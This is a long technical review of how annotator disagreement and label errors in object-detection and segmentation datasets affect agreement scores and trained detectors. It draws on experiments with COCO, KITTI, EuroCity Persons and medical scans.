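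If two doctors each outline a 100-pixel region and the regions share 70 pixels, the Dice score is 140/200, or 0.70, and the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. Each score can be calculated from the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. An IoU of 0.47, the average for the retina specialists, corresponds to a Dice score of 0.64. Readers who compare studies need to check which score each one reports.

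Neither score counts the background that both people left unmarked, so the background of a large scan doesn't raise agreement on a small tumour to 98%. However, the scores don't correct for chance, and a disagreement about a small object barely changes them when the image also contains a large one. Suppose two doctors outline the same 1,000 pixels of one tumour, and only one of them marks a second tumour of 20 pixels. The Dice score for the whole image is still 0.99. KAlOS-style matching avoids this by comparing the tumours one at a time, using the IoU of their masks, so the second tumour counts as a disagreement about one of the two objects.

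### Interpretation or inconsistency?

Krippendorff's alpha can be the same for two pairs of annotators who disagree for different reasons. In one pair, one annotator always labels cyclists waiting at red lights as pedestrians and the other always labels them as riders. In the other pair, the annotators disagree just as often because they are tired and click on the wrong class. Clearer rules would help only the first pair.

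*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, published in April 2026, offers a statistical model that separates these cases. In the model, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five things:

- μ_j, the meaning that annotators in general would give the item
- δ_ij, the way this annotator's stable interpretation of the item differs from it
- β_j, the difficulty of the item for everyone
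- ρ_i, the annotator's general tendency, such as being careless or strict
- σ_ijt, whatever affected the annotator on that occasion, such as fatigue or distraction

δ includes differences of interpretation, and σ includes inconsistency within one annotator. To tell them apart, researchers need the same person to judge the same item more than once. If the annotator calls the waiting cyclist a pedestrian every time, the label probably reflects an interpretation. If the answer changes, the change probably reflects a lapse or real uncertainty.

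The paper tests the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later they judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items differed more than annotators did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, the standard deviation was much larger for annotators (1.19) than for items (0.05). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items, which suggests that they had a settled interpretation even where others disagreed.

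The paper concludes that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. This is plausible, but the differences may lie partly in how people judge answers. In a further analysis, the four annotators varied widely in how readily they accepted answers (1.08), while whose answers they were judging made little difference (0.13). An annotator who seems inconsistent may just judge answers harshly. The model of self-rejected answers also can't distinguish a changed interpretation from a momentary lapse.

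Nobody in the study labelled images, but a detection team could collect similar data by asking annotators to relabel some images after a few weeks. KαLOS can treat one person's two attempts as two annotators and calculate alpha between them. The rough comparison of the retina specialists' work with their own earlier work suggests that each specialist's inconsistency could account for much of their disagreement with each other.

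### What agreement cannot show

A high score for a whole dataset can hide poor agreement on part of it. In another of Artstein's examples, four people rated the coherence of a computer character's replies. Alpha was 0.79 overall but only 0.10 for the evasive replies, which made up half the data. The annotators could tell good answers from evasions but could not reliably rate the evasions themselves. Agreement on large, nearby pedestrians could hide disagreement about distant ones in the same way, so it makes sense to report alpha separately by height and visibility.

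Annotators can also inflate agreement by discussing difficult cases or settling them by consensus before the team measures it. Krippendorff warns against both practices in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to text-analysis software. The annotators' labels will match, but a new group with the same written rules might not reproduce them.

Annotators who work independently can still agree on a wrong answer. Artstein calls reliable annotation necessary but not sufficient for correct annotation. If both annotators in the street example had overlooked five more pedestrians in the dark, alpha would still be 0.59, because an object that nobody marks is not counted in the table. In the underwater study, researchers could detect such shared misses only because they had clear photographs of the objects.

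## How do labels shape what a model learns?

If similar images carry conflicting labels, no single prediction can match them all, so the model learns a compromise. For classes, this is the average of the labels, while for box edges it depends on the loss function.

### Conflicting class labels

Suppose the training images contain 100 dark blurs that look alike, and annotators have labelled 42 of them as pedestrians. The usual class loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotated class. If the model gives each blur a probability s of being a pedestrian, the average loss is

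loss = −0.42 log s − 0.58 log(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = 0.42. The model therefore learns how often annotators label such a blur, which may differ from how often the blur is a person.

The size of the difference depends on two error rates. Let p be the probability that a blur really is a pedestrian, r1 the rate at which annotators miss pedestrians, and r0 the rate at which they mark background as a pedestrian. Then

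learned probability = (1 − r1)p + r0(1 − p)

If 60 of the 100 blurs are people, and annotators miss 30% of them but never mark background, the result is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.42

With a threshold of 0.5, the model would classify these blurs as pedestrians if it had been trained on perfect labels, but the missing labels lead it to classify them as background.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), derived the general condition. The learned probability exceeds 0.5 only if

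p > (0.5 − r0) / (1 − r1 − r0)

In the example, p has to exceed 0.71 for the score to pass the threshold. An obvious pedestrian, with p close to 1, still scores about 0.7, so the omissions first affect people who are hard to see. If annotators miss more than half of the pedestrians of some kind, even obvious pedestrians of that kind score below the threshold.

Errors in both directions can do less harm than errors in one. If annotators also marked 30% of the background patches as pedestrians, the learned probability would be 0.54 and the decision would be right again, though with less confidence. Errors in detection datasets are rarely balanced like this. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) points out that a box is usually good evidence of an object, but the lack of a box is much weaker evidence of background.

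Label errors can lower a detector's confidence without changing its test score. If annotators miss 30% of every kind of pedestrian, every confidence score shrinks by the same factor and the order of the detections stays the same. Average precision depends only on that order, so it need not change. But a car that brakes only for confidence scores above 0.5 would miss more people. *Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) reports that label errors tend to lower a detector's confidence, and cautions that mean average precision may not fully reflect this. *Perceptual quality-based model training under annotator label uncertainty* (Zhou, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023) reports a similar effect in image classification. On distorted test images, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, was 0.38 after training on clean labels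 and 2.17 after training on one human label per image.

### Missing boxes

A typical detector considers many candidate regions in each image and needs a training target for every one. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) describes the usual rule, which treats a region as a positive example if its overlap with an annotated box exceeds a threshold, such as an IoU of 0.5, and as a negative example otherwise. A man behind a van therefore counts as background if nobody boxed him.

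The loss for a background region is −log(1 − s), where s is the score for "object". If the detector gives the unlabelled man a score of 0.9, the loss is 2.3, compared with 0.1 if he had been labelled. Training therefore penalizes the detector most for its most confident correct detections of unlabelled objects. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes the same conflict in YOLO, a family of fast detectors. Training on labelled objects of a class raises the predicted probability that regions showing that class contain an object, while training on unlabelled ones lowers it.

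Yang and colleagues removed 10% of the bounding boxes from PASCAL VOC at random and ran a detector on each training image just before and just after it trained on that image. After training on an image, the detector was more likely to find the labelled objects in it and less likely to find the unlabelled ones. In one image, only a sofa had a label. The detector also found two monitors and a chair, but lost them each time it trained on the image. It later found them again because it had learned from other images what monitors and chairs look like. Over the first five epochs (passes through the training set), the detector found a growing share of the unlabelled objects, but the share rose more slowly than for labelled ones.

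Missing boxes also leave the detector with fewer positive examples, which alone could explain a worse result. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of boxes. One set kept every image but was missing some boxes from each, while the other had fewer images, all fully labelled. The fully labelled set produced better detectors on both PASCAL VOC and COCO, despite having less variety. This is good evidence that unlabelled objects do harm beyond reducing the number of positive examples.

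Researchers disagree about which part of a detector missing labels harm most. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* argues that the first stage is fairly safe because its background examples are unlikely to contain a well-centred object. The second stage classifies the regions that look most like objects, including objects that were never labelled. In the paper's experiments, training the first stage with missing labels made little difference. However, Yang and colleagues improved detection by changing only the first stage's loss, so that it no longer treated unlabelled regions as certain background. Missing labels probably affect both stages, by an amount that depends on how the detector picks its background examples.

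If annotators miss 10% of objects at random, the average training target for a clear object is still about 0.9, so the detector can still learn to find it. Omissions do much more harm when annotators usually skip a certain kind of object. If they box only one in five people under 20 pixels tall, the average target for such a person is at most about 0.2, however sharp the image. When a team knowingly leaves objects out, it can avoid training the detector to treat them as background by drawing ignore regions around them and excluding those regions from the loss.

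### Box edges

Suppose four annotators place the left edge of a pedestrian at 100, 100, 100 and 110 pixels. If the box loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 102.5. If it is the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 100. Moving the predicted edge from 100 to 101 would bring it one pixel closer to one annotation but one pixel further from the other three, so the total error would rise by two pixels. The single careless box therefore shifts the mean but not the median. Most datasets have only one box per object, but the same thing happens across objects that look alike.

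Many detectors use smooth L1 loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones. If the switch comes at one pixel, the best prediction in this example is about 100.3. But detectors usually measure error relative to the size of the box, so a 10-pixel error may count as small on a nearby pedestrian and large on a distant one.

The median helps little when annotators follow different rules. Suppose six of ten boxes around half-hidden people end at the visible part, at 100 pixels, and four extend to the guessed position of the feet, at 200. The mean is 140, which is wrong under both rules. The median is 100, but it would jump to 200 if two more boxes followed the full-body rule.

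Large box errors can also cause class errors. In *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020) randomly moved the coordinates of each box by up to 40% of its width or height, which lowered the average IoU with the original box to 0.45. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a candidate region that fits such an object perfectly would often count as background. Li and colleagues note that this makes errors hard to diagnose, because a high class loss can come from a wrong class label or a badly placed box.

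### Which errors cancel out?

Suppose annotators place the edge of a box 3 pixels too far out on average, which is a systematic error, with a random spread (standard deviation) of 4 pixels around that position. If the model in effect averages n similar boxes, its expected squared error is

3² + 4²/n

This is 9.16 with 100 boxes and 9.00 with 10,000. The random part is almost gone, but the model still draws the edge 3 pixels too far out.

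Random class errors lower the model's confidence, but its decision stays right as long as the correct class remains the most common label. With many classes, this can hold even when most labels are wrong. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct class still has 20% of the labels and each wrong class only about 9%. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculate that an ideal classifier tolerates up to 90% wrong labels in this case. If all the errors go to one class, as when annotators label cyclists as pedestrians, the limit is 50%.

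Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested what happens beyond the limit. They gave every training image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a random wrong label. Accuracy on the test images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had learned to give the true digit a low probability, as the averaging formula predicts.

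These limits apply only if the error rate is the same for every image of a class. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, studied the harder case in which it depends on the image. They compare how clearly the noisy and the correct labels favour the right class. For two classes, this "relative signal strength" is

(learned probability − 0.5) / (p − 0.5)

or zero if the result is negative. They then prove that, in the worst case, a model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least roughly

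ε/2 + c/(κ√n)

where n is the number of training images, c is a constant, and ε is the share of images whose signal strength does not exceed κ. More data shrinks the second term but has no effect on the first.

With 30% of pedestrians unlabelled, a fairly clear figure with p = 0.9 has a learned probability of 0.63 and a signal strength of 0.325. According to the formula, learning from these labels takes about nine times as many images as learning from perfect ones. The blur with p = 0.6 has a signal strength of zero because its most common label is wrong, and more images labelled the same way would only reinforce the mistake. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, deriving a lower limit on the error that is proportional to the noise level.

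### Errors tied to appearance

Errors that depend on an object's appearance are the hardest case because the model can learn them as a rule. If annotators tend to skip small, dark or half-hidden people, those traits help the model predict that a region has no label. The table shows a hypothetical dataset with 1,000 pedestrians and no false boxes.

| Pedestrians | Number | p | Share missed (r1) | Learned probability |
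|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, in daylight | 900 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.97 |
| Distant, in daylight | 80 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.72 |
| Distant, at night | 20 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.40 |

Annotators missed only 44 people, or 4.4%. If these omissions were spread evenly, the detector would give distant people at night a score of 0.76. Because the omissions are concentrated among those people, it gives them a score of 0.40 and misses them at a threshold of 0.5.

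Oyen and colleagues showed how much the pattern of label errors matters, using artificial data in which they knew the true probability of each class at every point. They trained a small network on up to ten classes and changed labels according to several patterns. When they spread the errors evenly, accuracy held up until close to the theoretical limit. When they concentrated the errors on the examples that most clearly belonged to their class, accuracy dropped markedly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. People mostly mislabel ambiguous examples, which have little influence on the decision either way, whereas consistent errors on clear examples create a new boundary in the wrong place. In street scenes, annotators' habit of skipping everyone on the far pavement could therefore do more damage than many mistakes on faint blurs.

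Real human errors may be milder than this worst case. Zhu and colleagues examined CIFAR-10N, which adds crowdsourced labels to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In the noisiest set of labels, 40% are wrong, yet they estimate that a wrong class is the most likely label for at most 4% of images. The result is encouraging for classification but is weaker evidence about detection, because every CIFAR-10 image shows one main object, which annotators can't overlook.

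### When does learning from noisy labels provably work?

Natarajan and colleagues proved that a model can learn from noisy labels almost as if they were correct. Their proof covers problems with two classes and uses a loss adjusted for the rate of labelling errors in each class, r1 and r0. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the error on correctly labelled examples approaches the lowest possible value. The model needs more data than it would with correct labels. Part of the bound on its error is proportional to 1/(1 − r1 − r0), so that part is about 1.4 times as large as with correct labels if the rates add up to 0.3, and 10 times as large if they add up to 0.9.

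The proof rests on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful in detection.

| Assumption | In detection |
|---|---|
| The examples are independent. | Regions in one image overlap, and neighbouring frames show the same street. |
| Each label is wrong independently of the others. | One overlooked person gives many regions the wrong target, and one annotator's habits affect many images. |
| The error rate depends only on the true class. | Annotators miss small, dark and hidden objects more often. |
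| The two error rates add up to less than 1. | This usually holds, but it fails for objects that nobody labels. |
| The team knows the error rates or can tune them. | It has to find missing objects before it can count them, and the rates differ between day and night. |
| Labels are classes. | Boxes also have edges, which the proof does not cover. |

The third assumption matters most. A single correction for the whole dataset would be too strong for nearby pedestrians and too weak for distant ones. A team could estimate separate rates by size and lighting, which would bring the problem closer to the one Natarajan and colleagues solved, but someone would have to relabel part of the data first. No correction can restore the missing labels for a kind of object that every annotator overlooks, and nearly all the volunteers overlooked some objects in murky water.

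### Memorising wrong labels

The averages above assume that a model treats similar images alike. A large network can also fit an image's label by using details unique to that image, which researchers call memorisation. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on test images. A larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

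Networks usually learn simple patterns before they memorise, as Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. When some training labels are random, accuracy on new images is therefore high early in training and falls once the network starts to fit those labels. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a likely reason. Images of the same class that share a pattern push the model's parameters in the same direction, while random errors push in different directions and largely cancel. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can hinder memorisation without making the network worse on real data.

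These findings encouraged engineers to stop training early and to treat examples with a high loss as probable errors. Later work suggests that both practices are less reliable when the errors are human. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N, networks memorise wrong human labels more easily than the same number of artificial ones, because people tend to err on misleading images. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that a network can fit such errors from the start of training, along with the correct labels, so there may be no early phase in which the errors stand out. For example, if annotators miss dark shapes beside parked cars, a detector could learn within a few epochs to treat those shapes as background.

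It is less clear how many human errors form such patterns. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compared how well networks predicted an image's label with and without that image in the training set. If a wrong label followed a shared pattern, the network should often predict it either way. But predictions of wrong labels depended on the image's presence more often when the labels came from humans than when they were artificial, which suggests that the networks memorised many human errors individually.

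The order in which a network learns correct and wrong labels also depends on how it is trained. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some of the answers wrong. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones, and a network trained on MNIST did the same, so networks do not always learn general patterns before they fit wrong labels. Each update used the whole training set, whereas detectors usually train on small batches, so the result may not carry over to them.

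Liu and Lu also found that memorisation can hide a pattern without destroying it. Even with 80% of the answers wrong, they recovered almost perfect addition by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. That filter relies on the known mathematics of modular addition, and nobody has an equivalent formula for recognising pedestrians. Zhu and colleagues had more practical success by limiting what the noisy labels could change. A network trained from start to finish on noisy labels overfitted, but a simple classifier using features learned without those labels stayed accurate as the noise increased.

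The harm from a memorised error also depends on how common the object is. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, models a network that reproduces the mix of labels it saw for each kind of example. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the majority label is wrong 20% of the time for a kind of object with one example, 10% with three and about 1% with eleven. Errors on common objects add more to the total error, but they are easier to correct. For rare objects, Liu shows that standard corrections can do worse than memorising the labels. A street dataset may contain thousands of adults walking in daylight and a few wheelchair users at night, so one or two missing boxes could determine whether the detector learns to find wheelchair users at night.

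## How much does performance change when the training labels change?

Theory suggests which label errors should do the most harm, but not how much a detector's performance will drop. To measure the drop, researchers train the same detector on the same images with different sets of labels. Some use software to add errors to the original labels, which lets them choose the exact kind and number of errors. Others ask people to label the images again, which produces realistic differences but usually changes several things at once.

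The results range from no measurable loss to almost complete failure. Much of this variation depends on whether several kinds of error occur together and whether the test labels follow the same rules as the training labels.

### Adding errors to COCO

Ryoo and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO after adding four kinds of error to the training labels. They changed objects' classes to random wrong ones, misplaced boxes, deleted boxes, and added boxes with a random class in a random place. Without added errors, the detector scored 37.4 out of 100 on mAP@50:95. The table shows how many points it lost at each error rate.

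| Error added | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Misplaced box | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Missing box | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Bogus box | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four together | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.8 |

The last row combines all four kinds of error, each at the stated rate, so it has more errors overall. At 5%, this explains the whole combined loss of 1.7 points, since the four separate losses add up to 1.9. At 20%, the separate losses add up to only 6.6 points, but the detector lost 10.8. With all four kinds at 40%, it scored 1.0. A plausible reason is that a detector can tolerate errors only while most labels for similar objects are right, and each added kind of error shrinks that majority.

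The detector's mix of mistakes hardly changed when the training labels contained a single kind of error, but with all four kinds at 20%, it more often reported objects where there were none. Correcting those false alarms would have raised its score at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by 7.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the detector trained on the original labels.

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues first added one error to each of 10% of the images in COCO-Traffic, a set of traffic scenes from COCO. This altered only 1.4% of the boxes, because most images contain several objects. Adding one error to each of 30% of the images altered about 4% of the boxes. Neither change affected mAP significantly. They then altered 10% and 30% of all boxes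 instead, and trained each detector 20 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

Wrong classes on 10% of the boxes in COCO-Traffic lowered the mAP of YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018, from 43 to 39. This drop is larger than the 1.4 points in the table above. The detectors and scoring rules differ, and COCO-Traffic has only about a tenth as many images as COCO, so there are fewer correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

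### Errors that mAP treats as equal

Mean average precision counts every wrong class the same. A detector that calls a bus a truck loses as much as one that calls a person a train. Chan and colleagues therefore propose a safety-weighted score, Object Precision Delta (OPD), which sorts the classes into groups such as vehicles and people. Like average precision, it is the area under a precision-recall curve, but it uses a different precision:

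weighted precision = TP / (TP + w × FP)

The weight w is 0.5 if the detector confuses two classes in the same group, 2 if it confuses classes from different groups, and 1 for other false positives. Suppose a detector reports ten cars and eight of them are cars. Its ordinary precision is 0.80. If the other two are trucks, the weighted precision is 8/(8 + 1), or 0.89. If they are people, it is 8/(8 + 4), or 0.67.

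When 10% of the training boxes had the wrong class, YOLOv3's OPD, a safety-weighted score, fell from 49 to 34, a relative drop of 31%. Its mAP fell from 43 to 39, a relative drop of only 9%. The calculation for the detector trained on faulty labels leaves out objects that the original detector got wrong. Leaving them out should make the task easier, so the omission probably doesn't explain the drop.

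Badly drawn boxes had a similar hidden effect. Chan and colleagues moved 10% of the boxes to random positions and made them 30% smaller. For a version of YOLOv3 with a lighter network, mAP fell from 44 to 43, within the margin of error, but OPD fell from 59 to 51. They suggest that the detector partly relies on size to tell groups apart, since objects in the same group tend to have boxes of similar size. Small objects such as people and stop signs seemed most likely to end up in the wrong group.

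OPD has limits as a measure of safety. Chan and colleagues chose the weights 0.5 and 2 after trying many combinations, and different weights would give a different drop. The weights also apply only to false positives, so OPD penalises a detector no more for missing a pedestrian entirely than for missing a parked bus.

### Moving boxes and outlines

Small shifts in a box reduce performance only slightly, but large ones can reduce it more than wrong classes do. In *Quantifying the Effects of Ground Truth Annotation Quality on Object Detection*, Agnew, Eising and colleagues (2023) distorted the boxes and masks in COCO and Cityscapes with two kinds of noise, which they call uniform and radial. They then trained Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also predicts masks. The table shows how much mAP fell at the highest noise level.

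| Dataset | Noise | Points lost on boxes | Points lost on masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Uniform | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| COCO | Radial | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| Cityscapes | Uniform | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Cityscapes | Radial | 10.1 | 3.3 |

These figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary carelessness. But they show that the form of the noise matters, because radial noise did much less damage to masks than to boxes. Average precision fell for every class except motorcycles, but by different amounts, so a team that looks only at the average across classes could overlook a large drop for pedestrians.

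The effect of label errors also depends on whether they are consistent or random. *How robust are deep object detectors to variability* tested this by changing the centre and size of the training boxes in infrared images of targets. Random variation in the boxes substantially reduced detection performance. Giving every box the same bias did not reduce it, but the network reproduced that bias in the boxes it predicted.

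This is compatible with the averaging argument, in which random errors cancel out and systematic ones remain. A detector that learns to add a margin around every target still finds every target, and a lenient test won't penalise it. A box that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall has an IoU of 0.83 with the true box, well above a threshold of 0.5. Random scatter cancels only with enough data, and until then it makes both the position and the background examples less reliable. Consistent boxes are therefore good for finding objects, but they can still be wrong for a system that must measure the distance to an object's edge.

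The medical evidence shows how well a model can average out random errors. In *Importance of the Quality of Annotation*, LaBella, Kop and colleagues (2026) used 119 MRI scans in which a urologist had outlined the prostate. They used software to make several versions of the 72 training scans, each with a fixed error size between 1 and 10 mm. In each slice, the software enlarged the outline by that amount, shrank it by that amount or left it alone, with equal probability. They trained one model on each version and one on the original outlines, then compared every model's outlines with the urologist's in 24 test scans.

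| Shift | Dice score between two altered versions | Dice score of the model on the test scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| 1 mm | 0.967 | 0.919 |
| 3 mm | 0.885 | 0.911 |
| 5 mm | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| 6 mm | 0.778 | 0.884 |
| 7 mm | 0.743 | 0.897 |
| 10 mm | 0.654 | 0.856 |

With alterations of 10 mm, two altered versions of the same outline agreed poorly with each other, but the model's outlines still matched the urologist's fairly closely. The drop in performance was statistically significant only for alterations above 5 mm, and LaBella and colleagues conclude that perfectly precise outlines may not always be necessary.

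The 5 mm limit is less certain than it sounds. A test with 24 patients can easily miss a small drop in performance, especially because the statistical test treated the scores as coming from different groups of patients. The model trained with 7 mm shifts did better than the one trained with 6 mm shifts, so chance differences between training runs are probably about as large as the drop at 5 mm. LaBella and colleagues also used unaltered outlines to choose the best version of each model, which a team with only poor labels could not do.

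Most importantly, the shifts had no consistent direction, unlike the errors of a doctor who always draws the outline too far out. LaBella and colleagues also note that real outlines differ in shape as well as size.

### Labelling the same images under different rules

Relabelling shows what happens when people change the rules, including changes that no simulation would think to make. Researchers tried this with KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 video frames from KITTI. They relabelled the vehicles under three rules:

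- Strict: box only the visible part of a vehicle, to within 3 pixels, and skip any vehicle that is smaller than 15 × 15 pixels or less than 20% visible.
- Complete: box every vehicle that the annotator can identify.
- Deletion only: remove duplicates and boxes that contain no visible vehicle, but add and resize nothing. This removed 612 boxes, or 8.2%.

They trained three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and DETR) on the original labels and on each of the three new sets. DETR is an early detector built on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. They then tested every trained detector on all four sets, which gave 48 scores. Better labels raised mAP@50 by up to 9%.

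All three detectors performed best when trained under the complete rule, whether the test labels followed the complete or the strict rule. The result is more convincing because it also held on test labels that followed a different rule from the training labels. Deleting the false boxes helped Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 but lowered DETR's score by 3 or 4 points. DETR is a transformer, and transformers tend to need more training data, so it may have done worse because it had fewer boxes to learn from, even though the deleted ones were wrong.

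The complete rule also produced the most boxes, so the gain may come from having more examples as well as better ones. One of the researchers drew the boxes, and even the strict rule left roughly 10% of the labels open to interpretation. For example, annotators have to guess how much of a partly hidden car is visible.

Tighter bounding boxes do not always improve detection much. *Effects of Target Classification on AI-Based Unexploded Ordnance Detection Performance* (Li, 2021) compares two sets of labels for the same 1,225 photographs of unexploded ordnance, one with tight boxes and one with loose boxes about twice the size of the object. The tight boxes took about 5 hours to draw and the loose ones 1.5 hours. YOLOv2, an early fast detector, reached an average precision of 90.4 with the tight boxes and 89.5 with the loose ones.

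Li apparently tested each detector on labels of its own style. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can learn either rule, but not that the two detectors locate objects equally well. If "twice the size" means twice the area, a loose box has an IoU of 0.5 with the tight one, which is the threshold Li used. If it means twice the width and height, the IoU is 0.25. A detector trained on loose boxes could therefore find every bomb and still fail a test that uses tight labels. That might not matter to a team that only needs to know where not to walk. The difference of 0.9 points could also be chance, since Li trained each detector once and tested it on about 184 images.

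### Relabelling COCO

Several teams have relabelled COCO, with mixed results. In *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022) relabelled part of COCO and part of Open Images, a large collection of photographs from Google. They trained five models on the old and new labels. Training or testing with the new labels improved results on Open Images, but improved only some of the scores on COCO.

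Another version of COCO, Sama-COCO, has tighter outlines and separates many of the groups that the original annotators labelled as crowds. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023) introduced it and found that the original outlines are noisy at the edges and tend not to follow the objects in front. Yet Faster R-CNN scored about the same whichever version it was trained on, according to *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022).

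Two later projects report clearer gains. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) presents COCO-ReM, a version of COCO with refined masks. Models learned faster from it and scored higher than larger models trained on the original labels. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) used a detector's predictions to correct COCO without manual relabelling, adding labels for more than 200,000 small objects. Models trained on the corrected labels consistently outperformed those trained on the originals.

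The choice of test labels may explain some of the disagreement about how much relabelling helps. A detector trained on refined masks will tend to do well on refined test masks, because it has learned the rules they follow. If the test set keeps the original labels, the same detector loses points for finding objects that the original annotators overlooked.

### Removing ambiguous pedestrians

Deleting doubtful labels changes the kind of mistakes a detector makes. Schwirten and colleagues used the EuroCity Persons data and scored each box by how people answered the question of whether it contained a human being:

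ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × 2 × |y − 0.5|

Here u is the share of annotators who could not tell, and y is the share of "yes" among the other answers. If nine out of ten people say yes and one says no, the ambiguity is 0.2. If six say yes and four say no, it is 0.8. Asking several people about every box would have cost too much, so the researchers used a model to predict the answers for the full dataset. They then removed every training box with an ambiguity of 0.65 or more, about 8.6% of the total.

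The detector's miss rate improved, except on heavily hidden people. The miss rate is an average over several false-alarm rates, so it can improve even if the detector finds fewer people. Scholz (2024) gives the counts on the original test labels in *Garbage in, Garbage out*, a thesis on the same experiment.

| Training labels | False alarms | People missed | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 2,929 | 3,001 | 18,352 |
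| Without the most ambiguous boxes | 1,982 | 3,652 | 17,701 |

Removing the boxes prevented 947 false alarms, but the detector missed 651 more people. Precision rose from 86% to 90%, and recall fell from 86% to 83%. Schwirten and colleagues describe this as better performance, which is fair by their measures. But for an emergency braking system, missing those 651 people could matter more than preventing the false alarms.

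The extra misses probably have two causes. Ambiguous people are often partly hidden, so removing them takes away many of the examples from which a detector could learn to recognise a head behind a parked car. Without ignore regions, people whose boxes were removed may also count as background during training.

Scholz also tried the opposite change, adding riders and distant groups of people to the pedestrian class. This gave the detector about 27,100 more training boxes, even after the most ambiguous ones were removed. The detector found more people in every part of the test, especially hidden ones, but precision fell by 1 to almost 5 points. Widening a class definition therefore works rather like lowering the confidence threshold, in that the detector finds more people but raises more false alarms.

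A smaller test by Scholz suggests that more checking does not always help. He compared several sets of labels for 6,000 of the training images. A labelling company had drawn new boxes, and other annotators had then removed doubtful ones and added people who had been missed. The detector trained on the company's unchecked boxes had the lowest miss rate in every category except heavily hidden people, for whom the original labels worked best. However, Scholz scored the detectors against the original labels, which may have penalised them for some of the corrections.

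### Which errors do the most damage?

In experiments that compare the main types of label error at the same rate, wrong classes do the most damage. Ryoo and colleagues found this on COCO, as did *Annotation Quality Versus Quantity for Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (2024) on parts of COCO and ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes. Ryoo and colleagues found misplaced boxes more harmful than missing ones, but the 2024 experiments found the reverse. The order probably depends on how far the software moved the boxes, since a slight shift is harmless and a large one amounts to deleting the correct box and adding a false one elsewhere. Extra boxes did the least harm in both Ryoo's and Chan's experiments.

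In real datasets, missing boxes probably reduce performance more in total than wrong classes do, because they are much more common. *Sfumato Supervision* (2024) compared COCO with LVIS, which has separate labels for the same photographs. COCO had no labels for 24.6% of the objects in the categories that LVIS had checked, but only 3.1% of the objects with well-matched outlines had different classes in the two datasets. In Ryoo's experiment, wrong classes at a rate of 5% lowered the detector's score by 0.9 points, while missing boxes at a rate of 20% lowered it by 1.3. A team that checks only class names because wrong classes rank first would miss the more common errors.

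### Is artificial noise easier to learn around?

A common objection to experiments with added errors is that the errors are random, so a detector can average them out, whereas human errors follow patterns that it can learn. Most of the simulations above do use random errors. Ryoo and colleagues, for example, chose wrong classes with equal probability so that the method would work on any dataset. Human annotators are more likely to skip small and hidden objects. They also simplify shapes in similar ways when they draw outlines, and COCO's outlines typically have fewer than half as many points as those in LVIS. A simulation that deletes 20% of boxes at random is therefore weak evidence of what happens when annotators skip most of the distant pedestrians.

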